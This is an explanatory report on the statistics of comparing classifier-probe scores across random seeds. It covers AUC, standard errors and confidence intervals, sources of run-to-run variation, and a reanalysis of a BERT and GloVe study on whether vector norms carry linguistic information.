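# Comparing probe scores across random seeds: run-to-run variation, confidence intervals and the overlap rule

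## What a probe score is and the statistics used to compare two of them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a larger model's internal representations to test whether they contain particular information. Its score changes slightly each time researchers retrain it, so small differences between probes are hard to interpret. For example, if two probes that predict the tense of a sentence's main verb score 0.9135 and 0.9118, the difference of 0.0017 might disappear after retraining.

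*Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) reports the two scores as 0.9135 ±0.0008 and 0.9118 ±0.0012, each averaged over many training runs. Klubička and Kelleher trained the first probe on sentence representations from BERT, a language model, and the second on the same representations after deliberately damaging them. Judging the difference requires knowing what the score measures and what the number after the ± is.

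### Probes and encoders

The encoder is the model under study, here BERT. It turns each word of a sentence into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Klubička and Kelleher averaged the word vectors from BERT's last layer to get one vector of the same length for each sentence.

The tense task is older and comes from *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018). It uses 100,000 sentences from books for training and 10,000 for testing, half with a main verb in the present and half in the past. No main-verb form appears in both the training and the test sentences, so a probe can't succeed by memorising that "walked" is past.

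To train a probe, researchers run every sentence through the encoder and keep the vectors. They then fit the probe (for Klubička and Kelleher, a neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units) to predict the label from the vector. Training changes only the probe's weights; the encoder stays fixed. In an early paper on the method, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and took care that measuring never affected the network. After training, researchers apply the probe to the test sentences and calculate its score. If the score is high, the vectors must contain information about tense that a small classifier can extract. As Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a high score does not show that the encoder uses that information.

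A single score means little on its own. Belinkov, for example, asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. Researchers therefore compare scores. Alain and Bengio compared layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and found that probe error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they probed. Conneau and colleagues compared encoders, using three architectures trained in eight different ways. Klubička and Kelleher compared a representation with an altered copy in which each sentence vector kept its direction but had a random length. Their 0.9118 is the score on the altered vectors. A lower score on these than on the originals would suggest that the lengths had carried information useful to the probe, although Klubička and Kelleher warn that a very small drop may be a side effect of the noise.

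*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares probe designs for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and its results informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The differences in such comparisons can be very small. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks on 12 combinations of model and dataset, choosing the best layer by its average score over three training runs. The scores of the two kinds of probe never differ by more than 0.01, and in 10 of the 12 combinations they differ by 0.005 or less.

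### What AUC measures

The scores above are AUCs, except for Alain and Bengio's errors and Belinkov's hypothetical 87.8. AUC stands for "area under the curve" and is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

Say that past tense is the positive class, and that the probe gives each of six test sentences a number, higher if the sentence looks more like past tense:

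| Sentence | Probe's output |
|---|---|
| past | 0.9 |
| past | 0.7 |
| present | 0.6 |
| past | 0.4 |
| present | 0.3 |
| present | 0.1 |

Three past and three present sentences make 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. In eight of them the past sentence has the higher output. The exception is the past sentence at 0.4, which ranks below the present sentence at 0.6. The AUC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie counts as half a pair. With that convention, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes, the fraction equals the area under the curve. (The curve in question plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off between "past" and "present" moves.)

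Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if the top sentence had scored 0.99 instead of 0.9. The full tense test set has 5,000 past and 5,000 present sentences, which make 25 million pairs, so a difference of 0.0017 means about 42,500 more pairs in the right order. This count doesn't show whether the same gap would appear after another training run.

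### Five runs worked by hand

Training a probe involves random choices, such as the starting values of its weights. A seed is the number that fixes those choices, and a run is one complete training and evaluation of a probe with one seed. Suppose that a researcher trains the same probe on the same data with five different seeds and gets these AUCs (the numbers are invented):

0.914, 0.910, 0.915, 0.912, 0.914

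Their sum is 4.565, so the mean is 0.913.

The standard deviation describes how far the runs spread around that mean. The five scores differ from it by +0.001, −0.003, +0.002, −0.001 and +0.001. The squares of these differences are 1, 9, 4, 1 and 1 millionths, which add up to 16 millionths. Dividing by four, one fewer than the number of runs, and taking the square root gives √0.000004 = 0.002. Dividing by five would give too small a spread on average, because the mean is calculated from the same five scores and is therefore closer to them than the true mean is. When the scores differ only because of the seed, this is the seed standard deviation. More runs give a better estimate of it but don't make it systematically smaller.

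The mean, however, gets more precise with more runs. The standard error measures its uncertainty and, for independent runs, equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. Here that is 0.002/√5, or about 0.0009. If the researcher repeated the exercise many times with five new seeds each time, the means would have a standard deviation of roughly this size. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

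The standard error formula uses one set of runs to estimate how much the mean would vary across further sets. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, checks the formula on blood sugar. A sample of 36 people has a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, so the formula gives a standard error of 30/√36 = 5 mg/dL. Habibzadeh then simulated 10,000 such samples, and the standard deviation of their means was 5.01 mg/dL.

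A confidence interval extends t standard errors to either side of the mean. The value of t comes from standard tables and depends on the confidence level and the number of runs. It is larger with few runs because the standard deviation is then estimated less precisely. For a 95 percent interval, *Error bars in experimental biology* (Cumming, Fidler and Vaux, 2007) gives t as about 4 with three runs and about 2 with ten or more. With five runs, t is 2.78 for a 95 percent interval and 4.60 for a 99 percent interval. The 95 percent interval for the invented scores is therefore 0.913 ± 0.0025, and the 99 percent interval is 0.913 ± 0.0041. Both are seed intervals, that is, confidence intervals for the mean score over seeds with the encoder and the data held fixed.

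### One symbol, several quantities

Authors write "±" before any of these quantities. For the same five scores:

| Number after the ± | Calculation | Value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | see above | 0.0020 | 0.9110 to 0.9150 |
| Standard error | 0.0020/√5 | 0.0009 | 0.9121 to 0.9139 |
| Arm of the 95 percent interval | 2.78 standard errors | 0.0025 | 0.9105 to 0.9155 |
| Arm of the 99 percent interval | 4.60 standard errors | 0.0041 | 0.9089 to 0.9171 |

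The margin of error of the 99 percent confidence interval is 4.6 times the standard error. A gap of 0.0017 between two probes would be almost twice the standard error, but less than the standard deviation and less than half the margin of error. A reader who mistakes one of these measures for another can easily misjudge how much the gap matters.

With twenty runs and the same standard deviation, the half-width of the 95 percent interval would be 0.0009, the same as the standard error with five runs. So readers can't interpret "±0.0009" unless they know both which quantity it gives and the number of runs. Klubička and Kelleher state that their ± marks a 99 percent interval over 50 runs.

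Many authors are less clear. NeurIPS (2026), one of the main machine-learning conferences, has a paper checklist that asks authors to state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which source of variation it captures. A blog post on AI evaluation, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, criticizes AI companies for nearly always plotting standard errors when they plot error bars at all. Standard errors give the shortest bars available, and Habibzadeh suspects that many authors in medicine choose them for that reason. A range of one standard error either side of the mean is also a confidence interval, but its confidence level is low and depends on the number of measurements. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* puts the level at 68 percent for large samples and only 58 percent for three measurements.

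### What a 95 percent interval means

A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true mean about 95 percent of the time. If a hundred researchers each trained the probe with five fresh seeds and calculated a 95 percent interval, about 95 of the intervals would contain the mean over all possible seeds. Any one interval, such as 0.9105 to 0.9155, either contains that mean or doesn't, and a researcher can't tell which from the interval alone. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists reading such an interval as having a 95 percent chance of containing the true mean among the common misinterpretations. Cumming and colleagues illustrate how the method works with twenty simulated experiments, in which 18 of the intervals happen to contain the true mean and two don't.

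The formula above assumes that the runs are independent and that their scores are roughly normally distributed (a bell curve). If these assumptions fail, a "95 percent" interval may contain the true mean much less than 95 percent of the time.

The interval also doesn't describe where individual runs will fall. With twenty runs and a standard deviation of 0.002 between runs, an interval of ±0.0009 around the mean would leave out most single runs. The chance that the mean of a repeat study falls inside the first study's 95 percent interval is also lower than 95 percent, because the second mean has its own error. *On variation and uncertainty* (Leppink, O'Sullivan and Winston, 2016) puts that chance at about 83 percent.

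### Testing a difference

To compare two probes, researchers usually start from the null hypothesis that both have the same mean score over all seeds. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the test were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Researchers fix a significance level, usually 0.05 or 0.01, before they look at the data, and call the difference significant if the p-value is at or below that level.

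The decision can be wrong in two ways. In the BERT example, a false positive would be concluding that random vector lengths lower the probe's mean score when they don't, and a false negative would be missing a real drop. If the null hypothesis is true and the assumptions hold, the false positive rate equals the significance level, so it is 5 percent at a level of 0.05. Power is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. It rises with the number of runs and falls as the seed standard deviation grows. Studies of the same effect can often disagree even when their power is decent. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies of a real effect each have 80 percent power, there is a 32 percent chance that one finds a significant result and the other doesn't.

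## Why the same probe scores differently each time it is trained

In Klubička and Kelleher's fifty runs of a probe, BERT and the test sentences stay the same and only the seed changes. The training program passes the seed to a pseudorandom generator, which turns it into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. The program uses this sequence to make all its random choices. Repeating a run with the same seed should therefore give the same probe, while a new seed changes all of these choices at once.

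### What a seed controls

Studies differ in how much they leave to the seed. It can set any of the following:

- The initial weights. A probe with a hidden layer has to start from random weights, because hidden units that start out identical receive identical updates and remain copies of each other. A probe without a hidden layer can start from zero.
- The order of the training data. Most programs update the weights after each mini-batch, a small group of examples, and the seed decides which examples go into which batch. Each update starts from the weights that the previous one left, so a new order takes training along a new path.
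- Random noise in the inputs. Klubička and Kelleher's altered vectors have random lengths, and a new draw of lengths gives the probe different inputs.
- The training examples. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, use the seed to draw between 32 and a million labelled examples from a larger pool.
- The split of the data. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, use each seed to divide a dataset afresh into about 64 percent training, 16 percent validation and 20 percent test examples, so even the test set changes.

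The seed also has indirect effects. Gao and colleagues probe every layer of a model and report the test score of the layer with the highest validation accuracy, so a new split can change which layer's score they report. Wu and Wei choose the layer of their simpler probe separately for each seed. Kramár and colleagues process the whole training set at every update, so there is no data order to shuffle and the seed changes only the initial weights.

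Varying one random choice in training can produce almost as much variation as varying all of them, so the total can't always be divided into a share for each choice. Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, tested this on image classifiers, with separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the random changes to the training images (flips, shifts and blanked-out patches). After one pass through the training data, the accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points when all three seeds varied, and varying only one of them gave 25 to 40 percent less variance. After 64 passes this difference was gone, and varying only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 for all three together.

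Jordan also multiplied a single weight by 1.001 early in a training run of 128 passes. The resulting network disagreed with the unaltered one on 5.14 percent of test predictions, almost the same as the 5.19 percent for networks with entirely different seeds. Jordan concludes that long training is extremely sensitive to its starting conditions, whatever the source of the change. That may be why the earlier studies Jordan reviews reach different conclusions about whether initial weights or data order matters more. Fixing a multilayer probe's initial weights and shuffling only the batches might therefore not reduce the spread at all. However, Jordan's networks have nine layers, and a probe with one hidden layer may be less sensitive.

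### Linear probes have one best solution

A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds an intercept. If the total is positive it predicts one class, and otherwise the other. Logistic regression is a common way to fit the weights. Gao and colleagues minimise this loss:

average of log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Here x is the vector of a training example, y its label (+1 or −1), w the weights and b the intercept. The first term is small when the probe places the examples far to the correct side of its boundary. The second term penalises large weights (regularisation), and λ sets its strength.

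This loss is convex: between any two settings of the weights, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Training therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the lowest loss. The penalty also ensures that only one set of weights reaches the lowest loss. If two different sets did, then halfway between them the first term would be no higher than the average of its two values, and ‖w‖² would be lower than its average by a quarter of the squared distance between the two sets. The midpoint would then have a lower loss than either, which is impossible. A similar argument shows that the intercept is also unique, as long as both classes occur in the training data. Training that converges therefore arrives at the same probe from any starting point. When Jordan repeatedly trained a regularised linear model on images, the variance in test accuracy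 was below 0.01 percent.

Without the penalty, the loss may have no lowest point. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the weights lowers the loss. An example for which y(w·x + b) equals 2 adds 0.127 to the loss before averaging, but only 0.018 after doubling and 0.002 after tripling. The weights then keep growing for as long as training continues, so the final probe depends on when training stops. This is common with probes, because the vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers and the datasets are small. Gao and colleagues could separate the training examples perfectly in 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer that they checked.

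A linear probe that stops training before it converges also depends partly on its initial weights. Kramár and colleagues stop after 1,000 updates, which may or may not be enough. Wu and Wei fit their penalised logistic regression with L-BFGS, an optimiser that normally runs until the loss stops falling, so any differences between seeds should come almost entirely from the training examples.

A hidden layer removes the guarantee of a single solution. In Klubička and Kelleher's probe with 100 hidden units, swapping two units together with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Each good solution therefore has an enormous number of reordered copies. A probe halfway between two copies is usually worse than either, which could not happen if the loss were convex. The copies all get the same score, but the loss also has low points where the probe makes different predictions,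 and the initial weights influence which one training reaches. An unlucky start can also leave the probe with fewer working units. With the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, a hidden unit that outputs zero for every training example gets no updates from the data.

### Measured spreads

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement with many seeds in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small language model on move lists from the board game Othello, then trained probes to predict whether each tile was empty, black or white. In the seventh layer of the model trained on random legal games, linear probes got 22.2 percent of the tiles wrong and probes with a hidden layer got 1.7 percent wrong. They repeated the experiment with 100 seeds to check that their results were not due to chance. The table compares their design with those of three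 studies from 2026.

| Study | Probe | Runs | What the seed changes | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | 100 | Not stated | Standard deviation of the error rate: 0.04 to 0.09 points |
| Li and colleagues | One hidden layer | 100 | Not stated | Standard deviation of the error rate: 0.03 to 0.10 points |
| Gao and colleagues | Penalised logistic regression | 5 | Training, validation and test split; through it, penalty and layer | Standard deviation of accuracy: 0.72 to 1.62 points on CounterFact, 0.28 to 0.85 on Cities |
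| Kramár and colleagues | Linear and several non-linear designs | 100 | Initial weights | High, especially for non-linear probes (shown as a plot) |
| Wu and Wei | Penalised logistic regression; a probe that scores every token | 3 | Training examples; for the second probe also batch order | 90 percent intervals for constants fitted to the scores |

The Othello spreads are small next to the 20.5-point gap between the two kinds of probe, but they matter for closer comparisons. In the model trained on championship games, the hidden-layer probes have error rates of 9.5 percent at layer 3 and 9.4 percent at layer 4, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.06 points. If those error rates were the true means, comparing a single run from each layer would rank the layers in the wrong order about one time in six (own calculation, assuming normally distributed scores).

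The linear Othello probes vary about as much as the others, which is surprising. Their loss is convex, so new initial weights alone should produce almost no spread when the probes are trained to convergence. The variation may come from a new data split for each seed, since Li and colleagues split their examples at random, 80 percent for training and 20 percent for validation. Mini-batch training that stopped before convergence could have the same effect.

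Gao and colleagues' results show how much the data can matter. Their probe has a single optimum for each training set and penalty, yet its standard deviations are the largest in the table. Even its smallest standard deviation on CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements, is eight times the largest for a linear Othello probe. Smaller datasets may account for part of this. The choice of layer may also contribute, because for each of the six models they probed, CounterFact accuracy varied more at the chosen layer than when averaged over all layers. But averaging would itself smooth out some variation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a layer.

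These figures come from splits that keep all statements about the same subject, or the same city, on the same side of the split. How the data is split can matter more than the seed. On CounterFact, the probe beat a more complex method called xRFM by an average of 1.94 points under ordinary random splits and by 0.01 under the grouped splits.

For Kramár and colleagues, only the initial weights change, and the larger spread for non-linear probes is what the convexity argument predicts. Their choice of design still mattered far more than the seed. Comparing the seed with the median validation loss for each design, the best one had a test loss of 0.025 and the simplest linear probe 0.064. (The loss is a weighted average of error rates.)

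In Wu and Wei's study, the effect of a seed should depend on the number of training examples. Two random draws of 32 examples from a pool of about a million will almost never share an example. Their dataset of harmful and harmless requests has 1,045,342 examples, of which 36,000 are set aside for testing. Two draws of a million from the rest must share about 99 percent of their examples, so the seed barely changes the training set. With a million training examples, Wu and Wei estimate an exponent for how fast probe error falls as the encoder gets larger. For the harmful-request data, the 90 percent interval for this exponent is 0.409 to 0.415, the narrowest of their six tasks. The shared examples may be one reason, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

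These spreads are also imprecise when they come from few runs. If scores are normally distributed, a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation is 0.88 to 1.16 times the estimate after 100 runs, 0.6 to 2.9 times after five, and 0.5 to 6.3 times after three (own calculation). The difference between the spreads of 0.72 and 1.62 points among Gao and colleagues' encoders could easily be chance.

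A researcher also can't assume that two probes with similar scores have the same spread across runs. Jordan trained one group of image classifiers without random changes to the images and another with only 20 percent of the training data. Both groups averaged about 87.5 percent accuracy, but the first had more than 3.5 times the variance of the second.

### Better networks or different mistakes

Jordan argues that when one run of a fully trained image network scores higher than another, it is mostly wrong to conclude that the higher-scoring run produced a better classifier.

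The evidence comes from 60,000 runs on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. After 64 passes through the training data, the networks averaged 94.42 percent accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. Jordan divided the test images into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, and the single best run was no better than average there. If some seeds had produced better networks, those networks should have had an advantage on both halves. Networks trained for only four passes did show such an advantage.

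The alternative is that each run makes its own mistakes on borderline images. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2 percent of the runs and another in 60.7 percent. If the two outcomes are independent, both should be correct in 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97 percent, of the runs. The observed figure was 21.83 percent. If all n test examples behave like this and example i is misclassified in a fraction εᵢ of the runs, the variance of the test error is

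(1/n²) × the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

An image that half the runs misclassify adds 0.25 to the sum, while one that only one run in a thousand misclassifies adds about 0.001. A few borderline images can therefore produce most of the variation.

Real differences between networks would make the observed variance larger than this formula predicts. Jordan uses the excess to estimate how much the networks' scores would vary on an unlimited supply of new images. For the fully trained networks, the estimated standard deviation is only 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 on the test set. After four passes of training, it is 0.52 points, compared with 0.56 on the test set, so most of the variation at that stage comes from real differences between networks.

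For problems with two classes, Jordan also derives the size of the variation from the error rate. The derivation assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among the examples that 30 percent of the runs call positive, 30 percent really are positive. Take an example that a fraction q of the runs calls positive. With probability q it is positive, and a random run is wrong with probability 1 − q. With probability 1 − q it is negative, and a random run is wrong with probability q. The total chance of an error is 2q(1 − q). The variance of the outcome between runs is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Over a test set of n examples, this gives

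variance of the test error ≈ error rate / 2n

plus a term for real differences between the networks, which is small after full training. The formula fitted the variation on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). For a classifier with 10 percent errors on 10,000 examples, it gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points.

### How far this applies to probes

The formula fails for a converged linear probe. If every run ends with the same weights, every run makes the same predictions, so q is 0 or 1 for each example. Such runs are calibrated only if the probe makes no mistakes. With 10 percent errors, the standard deviation of the probe's score would be zero instead of the 0.22 points the formula gives.

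The Othello probes allow a rough check of the formula. At the seventh layer, the linear probes' error rate is 13 times that of the probes with a hidden layer (22.2 against 1.7 percent). The standard deviation grows with the square root of the error rate, so if the formula held for both kinds of probe, the linear probes' standard deviation should be 3.6 times as large. Li and colleagues report nearly equal standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.05 points, as expected if convexity suppresses most of the variation in the linear probes. The check is loose because the task has three classes, the published figures are rounded, and nobody outside the study knows what the seeds changed.

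The argument about borderline examples is more plausible for probes with a hidden layer, but it has exceptions. The most important one for safety probes is a test set that differs in kind from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 points for new photographs of the same kind. For sketches of the same objects it was 0.257 points, so some seeds did produce networks that were better at sketches. All of Kramár and colleagues' test sets differ from the training data in this way. Picking the seed that did best on their validation data also lowered the test loss slightly, so part of a seed's advantage carried over to the test data. Some of their probes were therefore probably better than others, and didn't only make different mistakes.

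Unstable training is another exception. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points on new data. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself, so these figures don't apply directly to probes, but they do show that the size of a spread is weak evidence of whether the runs differ in quality.

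Agreement between scores can be just as misleading. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, give the example of two models that correctly classify opposite halves of the test set. Both have an accuracy of 0.5, so the standard deviation is zero, yet they disagree on every example. Du and Nguyen recommend reporting a second measure, such as the share of examples on which pairs of runs disagree. They found that measures of instability diverge most when the models are relatively stable, as one would expect most probes to be.

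AUC needs separate treatment because it averages over pairs of examples, while Jordan's formulas are for averages over single examples. In the tense test set, each past-tense sentence belongs to 5,000 pairs, and moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.0002. Small shifts among many borderline sentences could therefore produce differences as large as those Klubička and Kelleher compare.

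Jordan's split-half test works for AUC without any formula. A researcher with fifty trained probes can calculate each probe's AUC on two halves of the test set and correlate the two sets of scores. A clear positive correlation would mean that some seeds produce better probes. With fifty runs, however, correlations between about −0.28 and 0.28 are compatible with chance.

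## Averaging fifty runs and putting a 99 percent interval on the mean

Klubička and Kelleher average each probe's AUC over its 50 runs to deal with the variation between them. They treat two means as different only if their 99 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. They developed this procedure to find where in a vector an encoder stores information, and presented it in December 2022 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models.

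### Two places to keep information

A sentence vector can carry information in its dimension values (the individual numbers) and in its norm (the overall length). Most research looks at the dimension values. Klubička and Kelleher suspected that the norm matters too, partly because the norm of a word's vector often correlates with how common the word is. If they are right, cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two vectors are, loses information because it ignores the norm.

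Klubička and Kelleher compared two encoders, BERT and GloVe. BERT gives a word a different vector in each context. GloVe, an older method, gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers, based on which words occur near each other in a large collection of text. For both encoders, they averaged the word vectors over each sentence. They then ran ten probing tasks from Conneau and colleagues, always with the same probe, which they trained with the default settings of the scikit-learn library and did not tune. They list the use of a single kind of probe among the study's limitations.

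To separate the norm from the dimension values, they destroy one and leave the other intact. To destroy the norm, they draw a random new one and rescale the vector to match. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a norm of 5. If the new norm is 10, the vector becomes (6, 8), which points in the same direction. To destroy the dimension values, they draw random numbers and rescale them to the old norm. If the draw is (−5, 12), which has a norm of 13, rescaling it to a norm of 5 gives about (−1.9, 4.6). They do this separately for every sentence and then retrain the probe. They draw the random values from the range they observed for each encoder, such as norms between 7.19 and 13.29 for BERT. They keep the number of dimensions fixed because changing it would also change the probe's chance of finding an accidental pattern.

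Applying both kinds of noise leaves a completely random vector. One random baseline assigns random predictions to the test sentences, and a second trains the probe on random vectors, from which it can learn only how common each class is. Counting the original vectors, there are six conditions for each task and encoder, or 120 means in all.

### From fifty scores to an interval

Runs on the original vectors differ only in the probe's own random choices, while runs on damaged vectors also differ in the noise. Klubička and Kelleher call the 50 repetitions "essentially bootstrapping over the random seeds", although averaging fresh runs involves no resampling.

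As a formula, the seed interval over n runs is

mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the seed standard deviation. For 50 runs and 99 percent confidence, t is about 2.68. Since √50 is 7.07, the half-width of the interval is 0.38 times s. Intervals for other kinds of uncertainty have the same form. Raschka, for instance, uses it for the accuracy of a single model, but there n is the number of test examples and the standard error is √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/n).

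The formula also works backwards. Multiplying a published half-width by 2.64 gives the seed standard deviation behind it:

| Condition | Published half-width | Implied seed standard deviation (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, top constituents, original vectors | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| BERT, tense, original vectors | 0.0008 | 0.0021 |
| BERT, tense, norm destroyed | 0.0012 | 0.0032 |
| Tense, random predictions (GloVe table) | 0.0022 | 0.0058 |

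Random predictions vary most because each run ranks the test sentences from scratch, while trained probes agree about most of the ranking.

These figures assume that Klubička and Kelleher used the t formula, which is not established. They state the confidence level and the number of runs but not the calculation. The random baselines offer a partial check, because theory predicts their spread. If a probe's outputs have nothing to do with the labels, every ranking of the test sentences is equally likely, and the standard deviation of the AUC is

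√((a + b + 1)/(12ab))

for a positive and b negative examples. With 5,000 of each, as in the tense task, that is 0.0058, so a 99 percent interval over 50 runs should have a half-width of 0.0022. The four published half-widths for random baselines on tense are 0.0021, 0.0021, 0.0022 and 0.0024. A 95 percent interval would give 0.0016. The check can't identify the exact method, since replacing t with the corresponding value for a normal distribution (2.58) would give 0.0021.

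Three of the six conditions contain no information about the sentence, so their 60 means each have a true value of 0.5. All 60 of the 99 percent intervals contain 0.5, which is consistent with the 0.6 misses expected on average.

### Why not one run, or the best one?

Suppose that BERT's tense scores of 0.9135 for the original vectors and 0.9118 for those with random norms are the true means, and that scores are normally distributed with the standard deviations in the table. If each probe were trained only once, the vectors with random norms would score higher about one time in three. With 50 runs each, they would have the higher average less than one time in a thousand (own calculations).

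Reporting the best run would be worse. The best of 50 normally distributed scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which would be about 0.9183 for the original vectors and 0.9189 for the damaged ones. The order would reverse only because the damaged vectors' scores are more spread out. The expected best score also rises with the number of runs. With five runs it is only 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so researchers can raise it by training more probes.

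Selecting one run makes sense for someone who needs a probe to deploy. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs by validation loss, so the test data don't affect the choice. Their 95 percent error bars describe the uncertainty from seed choice, since another 100 seeds would produce a different probe with a different test score. Klubička and Kelleher want to compare kinds of vectors and don't need a particular probe. Their mean estimates how well a probe with an arbitrary seed does on each kind, but not the most that any probe could extract.

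### What the norm carries

The clearest evidence about the norm comes from vectors whose dimension values have been destroyed. These vectors keep only the norm of the original, so any score above the random baselines must come from the norm. The table lists these scores next to the mean for the original vectors.

| Task: what the probe predicts | GloVe, original | GloVe, only norm left | BERT, original | BERT, only norm left |
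|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six bins | 0.9475 | 0.5481 ±0.0013 | 0.9733 | 0.5047 ±0.0008 |
| Word content: which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.9974 | 0.5040 ±0.0011 | 0.9820 | 0.5013 ±0.0011 |
| Subject number: singular or plural | 0.8114 | 0.5003 ±0.0022 | 0.9074 | 0.4992 ±0.0021 |
| Object number: singular or plural | 0.7805 | 0.4994 ±0.0024 | 0.8674 | 0.5004 ±0.0023 |
| Tense of the main verb | 0.8632 | 0.5013 ±0.0025 | 0.9135 | 0.5007 ±0.0019 |
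| Coordination inversion: two clauses swapped or not | 0.5493 | 0.5003 ±0.0023 | 0.7472 | 0.5049 ±0.0021 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 0.7799 | 0.5137 ±0.0012 | 0.7751 | 0.5004 ±0.0013 |
| Top constituents: which of 20 sentence patterns | 0.9512 | 0.5331 ±0.0013 | 0.9562 | 0.5093 ±0.0019 |
| Bigram shift: two neighbouring words swapped or not | 0.5017 | 0.4990 ±0.0026 | 0.9382 | 0.5560 ±0.0025 |
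| Odd man out: a noun or verb replaced or not | 0.5291 | 0.5005 ±0.0021 | 0.6401 | 0.5272 ±0.0020 |

The original vectors beat the random baselines in every case except GloVe on bigram shift. That exception is inevitable because swapping two words doesn't change the average of their fixed vectors.

Most of the information is in the dimension values, since most scores fall to chance without them. Klubička and Kelleher conclude that GloVe's norm carries some information about sentence length, word content, tree depth and top constituents, and that BERT's carries some about bigram shift, odd man out and top constituents. In each case the remaining signal disappears when they destroy the norm as well.

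A separate analysis correlating norms with labels supports the main pattern. In GloVe, longer sentences tend to have shorter vectors (a correlation of −0.38). In BERT, sentences with swapped words (−0.32) or a replaced word (−0.23) tend to have shorter vectors. Klubička and Kelleher suggest that BERT's norm reflects whether words fit their context.

GloVe's word-content result is the weakest on their list. With only the norm left, the probe scores 0.5040, compared with 0.5006 for random vectors. The intervals, 0.5029 to 0.5051 and 0.4997 to 0.5015, don't overlap. Klubička and Kelleher call the difference small but still significant, and suggest that the unusual number of classes may explain its significance.

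Klubička and Kelleher are more sceptical of other small differences. Destroying only GloVe's norm lowers the score significantly on nine of the ten tasks (they write "all", but on bigram shift the score rises slightly, within overlapping intervals). The drops range from 0.0034 to 0.0110, and they discount them as a likely side effect of the noise because the drops are so consistently small. Yet the word-content effect they accept is also 0.0034 when measured from the random-vector baseline, so neither size nor significance distinguishes it from the drops they discount.

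The experiment's design gives a reason to treat the two comparisons differently. Random norms add noise to vectors that still contain plenty of information, and that noise may lower the probe's score even if the original norms carried no information. In the word-content comparison, both sets of vectors have random dimension values, so harmful noise can't explain why one set scores above chance.

### How the list changes with the rule

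Klubička and Kelleher state that if the intervals of two averages overlap, the scores might come from the same distribution and the difference is not significant. However, the intervals concern only the means, not the whole distributions. The overlap rule is also stricter than a direct test of the difference, which can sometimes find significance even when the intervals overlap.

The list of tasks for which the norm seems to matter depends on the criterion. The comparison below uses the published means and half-widths, and every row except the first is this report's own calculation.

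| Criterion | GloVe | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Klubička and Kelleher's list | Sentence length, word content, tree depth, top constituents | Top constituents, bigram shift, odd man out |
| Only norm left: interval lies above those of both random baselines | The same four | The same three and sentence length |
| As in the row above, and at least 0.005 above random vectors | Sentence length, tree depth, top constituents | Top constituents, bigram shift, odd man out |
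| Only norm left: interval lies above 0.5 | The same four as in the first row | Sentence length, word content, coordination inversion, top constituents, bigram shift, odd man out |
| Norm destroyed: score drops and intervals don't overlap | All except bigram shift | Word content, tree depth, top constituents |

Sentence length in BERT meets the stated rule but is missing from the published list. When only the norm is left, its interval starts at 0.5039, and the random baselines' intervals end at 0.5008 or below. An unstated minimum gap can't explain the omission, because the gap to random vectors is 0.0044, while word content in GloVe is listed with a gap of 0.0034. In the correlation analysis, BERT's norm is also weakly correlated with sentence length (−0.10).

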